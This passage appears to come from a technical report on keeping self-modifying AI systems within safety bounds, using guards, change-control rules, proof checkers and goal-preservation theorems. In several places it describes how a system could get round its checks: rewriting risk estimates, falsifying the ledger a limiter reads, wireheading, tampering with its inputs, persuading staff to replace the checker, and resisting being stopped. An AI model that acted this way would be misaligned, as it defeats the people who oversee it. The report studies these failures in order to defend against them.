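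Delay quickly reduces the margin. Suppose the monitor in the one-variable example sees only the current deviation, not the proposed commands. The untrusted controller might push outwards with the full 0.3 and the disturbance might add 0.1, so the backup has to take over whenever the deviation exceeds 0.5. If the switch operates one step late, the threshold falls to about 0.08. If it operates two steps late, no threshold works, because three outward commands in a row can take the deviation from 0 to 0.4, 0.88 and then 1.46. Measurement error also reduces the margin. If the sensor may be wrong by 0.05, the threshold of 0.5 falls to 0.45.

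A limiter must be able to block a payment, as a limit enforced by the bank can, rather than just email the finance director when spending passes €1,000. It must also cover every way the program can spend. If the program has a credit card as well as the bank account, a limit on the account does not restrict spending on the card.

The last condition requires a protected layer, a part of the system that modifications can neither alter nor bypass. This layer has to contain the monitor, the backup, the switch, and whatever data and computing power they depend on. Suppose the spending limiter runs on a separate computer but reads the day's total from a ledger that the program maintains. If the program were rewritten to record its payments only once a week, the limiter would fail even though its own code hadn't changed. It would also fail if the program could take away the processor time it needs.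 A program might make either change while looking for ways to run faster.

When a component modifies itself, nearly all the assurance has to come from the guard. With a fixed component, engineers can rely on both parts. If the component makes a dangerous proposal once in a thousand demands, and the guard independently fails to stop one in a thousand of those proposals, one demand in a million ends badly. After a rewrite, the component might make a dangerous proposal every time, and one demand in a thousand would then end badly. Bloomfield and Rushby associate traditional safety-critical systems with rates below one failure in a billion demands, which testing alone cannot establish. A guard simple enough to analyse completely might reach that level, which is the main reason to keep it small.

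### Protecting the goals instead of the outputs

The fixed part can also sit inside the learning system, around its goals. Nivel, Thórisson, Steunebrink and colleagues did this in AERA, an architecture they described in a 2013 report. AERA starts from a small "seed" of hand-written code and writes most of its later code itself. Their prototype learned to hold a spoken and visual dialogue with people by observing such dialogue.

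AERA's learned code consists of small cause-and-effect rules, which its designers call models. A model predicts the effect when it detects the cause, and if the effect is a goal, it makes the cause a subgoal. The system continually adds models and deletes those whose predictions become too unreliable. A model's reliability is its number of correct predictions divided by one more than its total predictions, so a model that was right nine times out of ten scores 9/11, or about 0.82.

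The system is bounded by its mission, architecture and resources. The mission comes from "drives", top-level goals that the programmer supplies and that may also express constraints. A fixed program, the executive, runs the models. The designers did not let the system rewrite how it manages its motivations, because it might then get round the constraints they had imposed.

This bound is weaker than a limit on outputs. The designers promise a best effort, restrict the architecture to missions that do not need rigorous determinism, and allow the system to postpone or discard lower-priority goals and constraints when resources run short. A low-priority constraint may therefore not hold when the system is under the most pressure.

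There is also a more general objection to protecting goals, which is that goal code can remain unchanged and stop steering behaviour. Consider a program that chooses the action a with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) · U(outcome),

where U gives the value of each outcome and P its estimated probability. Suppose that U assigns −1,000 to breaking the spending limit and +10 to paying a supplier early without breaking it, and that waiting is worth 0. If the program puts the chance of breaking the limit at 30 per cent, paying early has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−1,000) + 0.7 × 10 = −293, and the program waits. It then rewrites the part that estimates probabilities, and the new version puts the chance at 0.1 per cent. Paying early is now worth about +9, so the program pays. An inspector who compares U before and after the rewrite will find it identical, although the program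 now takes a risk that it previously refused.

AERA is vulnerable to the same problem. The priority of a subgoal depends partly on the product of the reliabilities of the models that link it to a drive. If three models each drop in reliability from 0.8 to 0.4, the product falls from 0.51 to 0.064. A fixed drive can therefore lose most of its influence when the learned models between it and the system's actions change. The system also ignores models whose reliability falls below a threshold, and it can adjust that threshold through commands the executive provides.

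The objection is sound for goal code, but there is a good reply for systems with a guard at the output. The fixed part should stand between the changing component and the world, so that no action takes effect without passing through it. A bank can refuse a payment that would exceed €1,000 without knowing the program's goals or the probabilities it assigns, so the limit holds even if these change. The fixed part must control the output using information that the changing component cannot corrupt.

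A fixed guard works for bounds it can check at the output, such as a sum of money or an aircraft's position. It works much less well for a goal such as giving patients good advice, because the guard would need nearly as much understanding as the component it guards. Designers who want more than a few hard limits still have to ask whether the system's goals will stay the same as it modifies itself.

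Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, two of whom helped design AERA, later tried to bring safety constraints into the reasoning of a system called Holon. In *The Holon System* (2022), they claim that this reasoning can ensure that combining parts preserves safety properties, for example that a machine stays out of a forbidden area of a factory floor. Their extended abstract contains no proof or experiment to support the claim. A physical barrier around the area would give the same protection without relying on the machine's reasoning.

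### When the bounds themselves have to change

A fixed boundary can also be wrong for the circumstances. Kurd, Kelly and colleagues discuss this problem for gas-turbine engines in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*. A major hazard in these engines is surge, violent pulsations of air that can cut thrust or destroy the engine. The controller has to keep enough distance from surge, called the surge margin, while it adjusts fuel flow, the compressor inlet vanes and the nozzle area.

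Kurd and Kelly had earlier designed a neural network that could keep learning in service. It included fuzzy rules, which let engineers interpret parts of its behaviour. Before deployment, they analysed the hazards by hand and derived bounds on the network's function. The network could then adapt within those bounds, and safety barriers kept its output from leaving them. The learning algorithm therefore needed no separate safety proof, as with the self-tuning controller with a safe interval of gains.

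In the later paper, Kurd and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough. If a turbine blade wears abruptly or overheats, the bounds may immediately become invalid. The paper's figures show how far the bounds might have to move. In expected conditions, the controller works to a surge margin of 6.6 per cent and a turbine blade temperature of 813°C. When the pilot needs all the available thrust to avoid a collision, these limits become 1 per cent and 1,730°C. Holding the engine to its normal limits in that situation might protect it but leave the pilot without enough thrust to avoid the collision. Kurd and colleagues also concede that engineers cannot practically determine such bounds for controllers with many inputs, and that they cannot treat several adaptive controllers as independent of one another.

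They propose to revise the bounds in flight. One layer of software would monitor the state of the engine and the mission, rank the risks and produce a safety policy, such as temporarily accepting a smaller surge margin. Search algorithms would then look for controller settings that satisfy the policy. Before adopting any settings, the system would test them on a detailed model of the engine and reject those that led to unacceptable risk. Switching settings could itself cause a spike in the output, so further limiters would smooth the transition.

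This loses much of the advantage of a fixed boundary. The guarantee now depends on the sensors, the policy generator and the engine model, rather than on bounds that engineers examined before certification. Kurd and colleagues suggest that machine learning could keep the model consistent with the engine's actual behaviour, so even the model would change. They acknowledge that much work remains, including assurance for the policies that the software generates.

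A more modest alternative would be to certify two sets of bounds in advance, one for normal flight and one for emergencies, and to put the rule that chooses between them in the protected layer. This would fit the cases Kurd and colleagues have in mind, because they distinguish unexpected conditions from unknown ones and require engineers to identify the hazards beforehand. But a false collision warning could still switch a healthy engine to limits that might ruin it, and the two sets might not cover a new kind of damage.

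### Approving changes in advance

Regulators face a similar choice when they approve a product that will later change. They can require a new review for each change, which may make frequent updates impractical, or approve a range of changes in advance, along with a procedure for making them.

The second course has proved difficult in aviation. In research sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Wilkinson and colleagues compared one example of an adaptive controller with every objective in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. They concluded that it was extremely difficult to say which objectives apply to adaptive systems in general, but possible for a specific system. They also identified further objectives for the system as a whole, because requirements on software alone might not allow adequate verification. Their 2016 report is not FAA policy. For unmanned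 aircraft, Bloomfield and Rushby note that the industry standard F3269-17 endorses runtime checks by conventionally engineered components.

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has gone further in approving changes beforehand. A manufacturer may submit a predetermined change control plan along with an application to market an AI-enabled device. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission for each. The current recommendations are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

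| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer provides | Role in a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Defines the permitted changes |
| Modification protocol | The methods for developing, validating and implementing them | Acts as the acceptance gate |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will reduce the risks | Argues that the permitted changes keep the device safe and effective |

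The December 2024 version of the FDA's recommendations divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The FDA also asks manufacturers to trace each proposed modification to the parts of the protocol that support it. The recommendations are not binding, so a manufacturer may use another approach that meets the law.

The plan's scope is deliberately narrow. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the agency recommends a limited number of specific modifications, and Mondaq explains that a change outside the plan, or one that departs from its protocol, can require a new submission. A plan could cover software that retrains on new scans from the same type of machine, but could hardly cover a system allowed to write any code, because nobody could list the modifications or assess their impact in advance. An authorised plan is also not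 a proof, because its protocol relies largely on performance tests, and the system may still deteriorate gradually over a series of updates that each pass.

Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains a comparable rule. After a substantial modification, a high-risk AI system normally needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after they reach the market, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires that description to include the technical measures that keep the system compliant throughout.

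The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas under the AI Act the providers of many high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. In those cases, the European exemption is only as reliable as the provider's own analysis, unless an authority later inspects it. Both regimes also work only if someone can describe the changes before they happen.

Devices built on generative AI make that harder. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate them. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper as a basis for dialogue, not draft guidance or policy. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), such devices can change through their underlying model, prompts, user interface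 or guardrails, and many rely on models from other companies that disclose little about how they built them. A manufacturer can't plan for an update that its supplier hasn't announced, but it can keep its own fixed checks on the device's outputs and, if the contract allows, decide whether to install the update. Changes to the guardrails need separate and stricter approval because approval of the other changes may depend on those guardrails.

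## Proving each change before it is made

Regulators who approve changes in advance need a list of them, and nobody can write that list for a system that may produce any code. A mathematical proof can replace the list. The system may propose any rewrite, but the acceptance gate adopts it only if a proof shows that the new code meets a stated condition. A proof can cover every input the new code might receive, which a set of tests usually can't. But the condition has to be the right one, and a system that acts on proofs has difficulty approving a successor that also acts on proofs.

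### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how to write mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine's initial software has two parts. One part deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning program. The other, the proof searcher, starts from axioms, which are statements it takes as given. They describe how each instruction changes the hardware's state, what the initial software is, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function, a formula that scores how well the machine does over its lifetime. The axioms also include standard arithmetic and probability theory. The machine then works as follows:

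1. The proof searcher runs short programs that can read any part of the machine's memory. Each program may write down a candidate rewrite and build a proof line by line. Every line must be an axiom, an observed fact about the memory, or a consequence of earlier lines.
2. The machine checks whether the last line is a "target theorem". This states that, at a given time, switching to the candidate has higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
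3. If it is, and the given time has not yet passed, the machine waits for that time and hands control to the candidate, which may overwrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware.

If the machine leaves its software as it is, it keeps searching for changes. Suppose one candidate would raise utility from 100 to 110, but the searcher would soon find another that would raise it to 130. The target theorem for the first candidate is then false, because waiting is better. The machine therefore doesn't automatically make the first improvement it finds.

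Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows from this comparison. For any utility function that one can write as a formula, and any consistent set of axioms, a rewrite adopted in this way has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. Schmidhuber calls such rewrites globally optimal, though the theorem compares them only with what the present searcher would find later, not with every possible program. It also doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any rewrite.

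The search may also take far too long. It divides its time among proof-writing programs according to a probability assigned to each in advance. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions might have a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The search could then take around 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone, turning one second of work into about three trillion years. The theory correctly treats this factor as a constant, but a constant this large can make the search impractical. The machine could speed up its searcher by rewriting it, but it would first have to find a proof for that rewrite with the slow searcher.

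Gödel's work implies that some useful rewrites have no proof. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much in such cases either, but engineers often adopt changes they have only tested, giving up the certainty that a proof would provide.

Consistent axioms can still be false, because consistency means only that they don't contradict one another. Suppose one axiom is that no supplier ever sends an invoice above €100. The spending program could then prove that checking for larger invoices wastes time, and delete the check. The axioms are consistent and the proof is valid, but the next invoice may be for €5,000. The axioms must also be true to guarantee that a rewrite is as good as its proof implies. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly argues that all agents based on logical proof have to assume how probable different environments are, so their proofs about the environment are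 no more reliable than statistical calculations.

### Higher utility does not mean staying within bounds

The target theorem is about utility, so it protects a limit only as far as the utility function does. Suppose the spending program is a Gödel machine whose utility is the number of invoices it pays on time. It now pays eight a day while staying within the €1,000 limit. A candidate rewrite would ignore the limit and pay ten. The machine can prove that the rewrite has higher utility, so it will adopt it.

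The company could subtract 50 points for every day on which the program breaks the limit. Consider a candidate that pays two more invoices a day but has a 2 per cent chance of overspending. The expected penalty is 0.02 × 50 = 1 point, which is less than the gain of 2, so the machine still adopts it. A penalty of 200 would stop this candidate, but not one with the same gain and a 0.5 per cent chance of overspending. With any finite penalty, the machine will still adopt a candidate whose chance of overspending is small enough relative to its gain.

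An infinite penalty doesn't solve the problem either. If the current program and the candidate both have some chance of overspending, both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so comparing expected utilities can't distinguish a small risk from a large one.

A reliable gate must instead require a proof that the new version will stay in the allowed region for every input the designers consider possible. This is the second condition of the induction described at the beginning. The designers can still require a proof of higher utility, so that the system doesn't adopt safe but useless changes.

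The proof must also cover everything that happens after the change. According to *2006* (2007), a survey of the history and prospects of AI, even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher can be optimal. After such a rewrite, there may be nothing left to check later changes, so the last proof must already have ruled out any that would break the limit.

### Löb's theorem and the successor that acts on proofs

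Things can still go wrong when the gate requires the right condition. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show how in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, using an agent much like a Gödel machine. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component suggests another action, with a proof that this action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the default.

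The proofs are in a formal theory T, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference. An example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can see that this agent never does worse than its default. Now suppose the agent wants to replace itself with a version of the same design that has a better suggester. The obvious argument for allowing this has three lines:

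1. The new version takes an action only if the action is the default or T proves it acceptable.
2. Whatever T proves acceptable is acceptable.
3. Therefore, provided the default is acceptable, the new version takes only acceptable actions.

The agent can establish line 1 by analysing the new version's code. It must also prove line 2, and T is the only theory it has. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows why this fails. If □φ stands for "T proves φ", the theorem states:

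If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. The derivation uses three facts about any standard theory that includes enough arithmetic:

(a) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.

(b) T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).

(c) T proves □φ → □□φ.

It also uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself, built so that T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. The proof then runs:

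1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ). By (a) and (b), T also proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
2. By (c), T proves □ψ → □□ψ. Together with step 1, this gives □ψ → □φ.
3. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then, by step 2, T proves □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. By (a), T proves □ψ.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give φ.

For the spending program, let φ be the statement "paying this €5,000 invoice keeps today's total within €1,000". Line 2 of the agent's argument has to cover every action, including this one, so T would have to prove □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove φ, which is false. The same reasoning applies to every other action, so any theory strong enough to justify the successor this way would also prove that every action stays within the limit. A theory that proves only true statements therefore can't be used to approve the successor this way. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*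 (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes this problem, which is called the Löbian obstacle.

An agent can still prove things about a successor's code. If the successor is a short spending rule, for example, the agent can read the rule and prove directly that it never overspends. The obstacle arises when the agent knows only that the successor will act on whatever it proves.

A system that makes itself more intelligent is likely to be in that position. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New report* (2015) on their work explains, an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. It therefore has to reason about the successor more abstractly, for example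 as a system that acts only on proofs.

The obstacle also limits what a Gödel machine can achieve. Schmidhuber writes that a proof of a target theorem automatically shows that the change is good for all the later self-modifications it affects. This is true once the machine has such a proof, but Fallenstein and Soares expect the proof to be very difficult to find if the machine will go on choosing actions by proof, because the comparison then depends on what those future proofs will lead it to do. Schmidhuber's example of an easy case avoids this difficulty. Pressing a lever repeatedly earns the maximum reward, so the machine can prove that it should stop its long preparations and start pressing. No later discovery could beat the maximum, so the machine doesn't need to trust any future proof.

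### Putting a task off forever

Adding line 2 to the agent's axioms would not solve the problem, because it would make the theory inconsistent and let the agent justify some very bad decisions. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent whose only goal is that someone or something press a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press it or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed later. The button gets pressed either way, so the agent concludes that waiting is fine. Each later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

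Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC without the extra axiom can't complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button. The obstacle that blocks harmless rewrites also blocks this mistake, so a good repair has to allow those rewrites while still preventing the mistake.

The paradox also partly answers the objection that no practical AI system decides everything by formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. But the mistake about the button requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning enough, whether or not that reasoning consists of proofs. Fallenstein and Soares also expect self-improving systems to use formal logic when they need very high confidence about a future version's source code, a task it suits well.

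### Repairs that keep formal proof

The simplest repair is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each theory Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ plus the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the axiom that T₆'s theorems are true. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't justify an eighth in the same way. Fallenstein and Soares, who take this method from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, consider it unsatisfactory.

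For a system with a finite life, the method works better than the example of seven rewrites suggests. In the model, keeping the same code also counts as choosing a successor, so an agent that makes one decision a second would use up 10,000 levels in under three hours. But the designers can start at level one trillion, which would last more than 31,000 years. This requires no stronger an assumption than starting at level seven, because a single standard assumption about very large sets implies that every theory in the sequence is consistent.

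A more practical drawback is that an agent can't use this argument to justify returning to an earlier version. An agent at level six, for example, couldn't reinstate its level-seven predecessor this way, even if the upgrade turned out to be faulty. Engineers could still restore the old version from outside.

Fallenstein and Soares consider another repair more promising. It uses an infinite sequence of theories, all of which prove only true statements, and each theory can prove that the next one is reliable. The numbering goes up instead of down, so the agent never runs out of levels. Each theory can establish the next one's reliability only for statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a computer can check each individual case. Their example of ψ(ℓ) is "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world".

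Many bounds have this form. The spending limit can be stated as "after every finite sequence of invoices, today's total is at most €1,000", and anyone can check a single sequence by running the program, if the program always finishes. The goal that somebody eventually press the button doesn't have this form, because no finite amount of waiting could show that it had failed. Endless postponement can't arise in this sequence. If every version waited because it had proved that a later one would press the button, they would have proved something false, which is impossible in theories that prove only true statements.

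The result therefore fits safety limits well, but it applies only to environments that a computer could simulate, and for utilities it also requires future rewards to be discounted in a computable way. Fallenstein and Soares say they can use the result to approve successors much as in their original argument, but they omit the details for lack of space.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the underlying logic instead. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, used in many models in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. It then offers two logics that avoid the obstacle and, it argues, still give a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief. An agent that reasoned in one of them could avoid this contradiction. Whether its successors would stay within a limit depends on what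 the new logic still allows it to prove about them.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem is about proof, so several researchers have tried to replace certainty with probability. Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. The system can estimate those probabilities to within any margin of error but can't determine them exactly, which avoids a direct contradiction. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox affects this system in almost the same form as it affects systems based on proof.

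Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, set so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor has a form of self-trust. Roughly, given only that tomorrow's probability for a statement will be above 90 per cent, today's probability for it will be at least about 90 per cent.

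The Löbian obstacle prevents a proof-based system from having this kind of trust in a later self. But the property holds only in the limit, as the number of days goes to infinity, and there is no general date by which the error must be small. A gate that must approve or reject the fortieth rewrite therefore can't use it to bound the chance of a mistake. The property also concerns only beliefs, so a successor with accurate beliefs may still choose to overspend.

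*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses another possibility, a "heuristic estimator" that revises its estimates whenever it receives a new argument. If such an estimator learned that a good argument for some conclusion exists, it could perhaps change its estimate without seeing the argument. The paper suggests that Löb's theorem and similar obstructions don't seem to apply, but calls this kind of self-trust only plausible. A new argument can also overturn any estimate, so the gate might accept a change that it would later reject.

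The most developed recent work on the subject, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), considers agents that maximise expected utility rather than relying on proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it. They study updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

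Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. It assumes that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on the code that produces it. For every plan that includes self-modification, there is then a plan without it that produces the same behaviour and has the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in one enormous calculation, and no version of it has to trust another.

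An agent that decides one step at a time does have to consider whether it can trust its other decisions, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice and can't remember its other choice. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that its other choice is red is q, pressing red is worth 5q and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q). It will press red whenever q is above two thirds, even though pressing green both times would pay twice as much as pressing red both times, so it has a reason to rewrite itself.

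Demski and colleagues can rule this out by assuming that the agent never faces such a problem, but they call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable". They then use narrower ones, for example that a self-modification changes the response to only one situation and can't trigger further modifications. Another of their assumptions concerns the agent's confidence in its own later choices. An unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes it and finds that any error passes into the final result without growing. To remove the error, the agent would have to learn to predict its later choices ever more accurately for every possible self-modification, and the note doesn't show that it will.

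Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. Even a complete theorem of this kind would concern an agent's motives and would not establish that its behaviour stays within bounds. A program that valued prompt payment more than the spending limit could tile and still overspend every day. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer to change itself may also be indifferent, and so might still make the change.

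### A checker that stays the same

Engineers can avoid the obstacle if they don't need the system to approve its successors by its own reasoning. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that the problem becomes much easier if the first agent allows the second only to think, not to act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean preventing it from rewriting the code that checks its changes.

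George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s so that an operating system could safely run programs from untrusted sources. The host system publishes a safety policy, and the program's supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys it. A small checker on the host examines the proof before the program runs. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one only requires mechanically confirming that each line follows from earlier ones. The checker doesn't need to know who wrote the program or how they found the proof.

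In a self-modifying system, the current version can play the part of the supplier. The checker sits in the protected layer and accepts a new version S′ only with a proof, in a fixed theory T, of a statement such as:

For every sequence of invoices, S′ keeps the day's total at or below €1,000 and never alters the checker.

This statement is about invoices and memory, not about what T can prove, so the current version never has to show that T is reliable. The engineers have to believe that T is reliable, but they can do so from outside the system, as they do when they rely on ordinary mathematics. If T proves only true statements about the program and the checker works correctly, every accepted version stays within the limit and leaves the checker in place to examine the next one.

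Löb's theorem still prevents anyone from using T to prove that everything T proves is true, but the arrangement doesn't need that proof. The engineers use a stronger assumption than the system does, but only once, whereas the descending sequence of theories uses up one level for every successor.

The following table shows how such a checker would treat four proposed spending rules.

| Proposed rule | Does it keep the limit? | What the checker does |
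|---|---|---|
| Pay the smallest invoices first, as long as the total stays within €1,000 | Yes, and the proof is short | Accepts it |
| Pay any invoice under €300 on receipt | No, as the €250 invoice showed earlier | Rejects it, since no valid proof exists |
| Pay if a neural network recommends it and the total stays within €1,000 | Yes, whatever the network recommends | Accepts it |
| Pay if a neural network trained to respect the limit recommends it | Perhaps | Rejects it unless someone proves it for every input |

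The checker accepts the third rule without analyzing the network, because the explicit comparison with €1,000 is enough to prove that the limit holds. It may reject the fourth even if the network would never overspend. A sound verifier never approves a rule that violates the specification, but it may reject some that satisfy it. Rice's theorem, discussed in the section on undecidability, implies that no sound verifier can avoid such rejections for all programs.

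Proofs can also cover programs that change while they run. In 2007, Cai, Shao and Vaynberg published a method for verifying self-modifying machine code. The method treats the instructions in memory as data the program may alter. The frame conditions described earlier, which limit what code may alter, serve a similar purpose. If the designers prove that a program stays within its limit through every change it can make to itself, they don't need a separate gate for those changes. But the proof must describe all of those changes in advance, at least in general terms.

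A fixed checker limits how far the system can develop. If the designers allow the checker to be replaced, the system can propose a faster one and prove that it accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one. The system doesn't have to prove that the conclusions of those proofs are true, so the obstacle doesn't arise. But if the new checker uses additional axioms to approve more programs, T generally can't prove that those axioms are safe to rely on, and the obstacle returns. The system can become faster and more capable within T, but a person has to approve any extension of T itself.

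This restriction matters little for a program that pays invoices, because the proofs it needs are elementary. It would matter more for a system expected to surpass human mathematicians, since its designers might one day have to judge axioms they don't fully understand. Even then, ZFC is strong enough for nearly all existing mathematics, and a proof that a program respects a limit is unlikely to need more. A harder problem for most AI systems is finding a proof about a large neural network, or stating precisely what the proof should establish.

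The guarantee also depends on the checker staying in place. Demski and colleagues worry that a highly capable system might be motivated to remove its safeguards, either by modifying itself or by manipulating people. A protected layer prevents the system from changing the checker directly, but not from persuading an employee to replace it.

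## Whether a system would preserve its own goals

Safeguards are easier to maintain if the system has no incentive to remove them. In a 2008 paper on what he called "basic AI drives", the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to keep its goals as they are. If so, designers who once give a system the right goals can expect its successors to have them too. The argument has three premises:

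1. The system predicts how a modification would change its later behaviour.
2. It judges that behaviour by the goals it has now.
3. A successor with different goals would serve the present goals worse.

Suppose the spending program's goal is to pay as many invoices on time as it can without exceeding €1,000 a day, and it considers a rewrite that drops the limit from the goal. The new version would overspend whenever that let it pay more invoices on time. The current version decides whether to adopt the rewrite, and it counts overspending as a failure, so it rejects the rewrite.

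Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that is present unless something specifically counteracts it, which is much weaker than a guarantee. The third premise, for example, has exceptions. If a supplier gave discounts only to programs whose code ranked prompt payment above everything else, a program with a different goal might serve that goal best by changing it.

### Three ways of valuing the future

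Everitt and colleagues turned the argument into theorems, using the model described earlier, in which each action also selects the next policy. The agent can make any modification at any time, including to its utility function. Every step has a utility between 0 and 1 and counts γ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The agent's total utility is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ). The model excludes cases like the supplier's discount, because neither the utility of an outcome nor the environment's response depends on the modification.

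The model has three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but works out what its later policies would do.

Let the spending program's utility for a day be the share of invoices it pays on time, or 0 if it breaks the limit. It now scores 0.8 a day, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so keeping its current goal is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. The program could instead adopt a utility function that gives every outcome a 1. Nothing would then keep it within the limit, so suppose it would overspend every day from tomorrow.

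| Kind of agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of adopting the new one | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Adopts it |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | May do either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | Rejects it |

The hedonistic agent counts 1 for every day, while the realistic one counts today's 0.8 and nothing afterwards. Everitt and colleagues prove that giving every outcome the top score is always an optimal move for a hedonistic agent. Their example is a chess program that discovers it can change its utility function by typing a command into the text interface for entering moves. After using the command, it no longer needs to win. In the worst case, it acts only to keep itself running, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no such incentive, but it may damage its own circuitry by accident because it doesn't account for the consequences.

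The proof of the theorem about realistic agents is an induction like the one at the start of this report. Suppose the current policy is optimal by the original utility function, and a successor would do worse after some event the agent considers possible. Choosing that successor then has a lower expected value than keeping the original policy, so an optimal agent doesn't choose it. The next policy is therefore optimal too, and so is every later one.

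A realistic agent would also reject the earlier rewrite that leaves the goal code untouched but lowers the program's estimate of the risk of overspending, because the agent would judge the new version by its own current estimate of that risk.

The result depends on narrow assumptions, however. The agent must know what each modification would do, and "worse" means worse according to the agent's own beliefs. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is nearly a tautology to say a realistic agent performs well, since its value function is defined as the performance they want. The theorem also covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. A later version might behave badly in other situations, which would matter if someone else interfered with the system.

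### Earlier results, and a gap they reveal

According to Everitt and colleagues, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's 2011 work already contained a similar model, in which some actions change the agent's future program, and a way of valuing the future equivalent to the realistic agent's. In 2012, Orseau and Ring modelled an environment that can change the agent. Everitt and colleagues don't model that possibility, so their theorem doesn't cover an attacker who edits the spending program or an owner who restores an old version.

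Another of Ring and Orseau's 2011 papers concerns an agent that can alter its own inputs with what they called a delusion box. An agent that maximises a reward signal will use the box to give itself the highest reward. If the agent could be destroyed, it will still deal with the outside world, but only to survive. Its goal has not changed. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule this out. Their realistic chess program would leave its utility function alone, but might still tamper with the board it reads to see who has won. The spending program could likewise keep its limit and falsify the ledger, if its utility depends on what the ledger shows.

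Bill Hibbard had also proved a version of the goal-preservation argument, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He showed that an agent that modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases its expected value will not change its utility function or its discounting. Everitt and colleagues point out that this establishes only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. An ignorant agent also has such a policy, but some of its other optimal policies are disastrous. Their own theorem is more useful for safety because it covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

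### Agents that are nearly optimal

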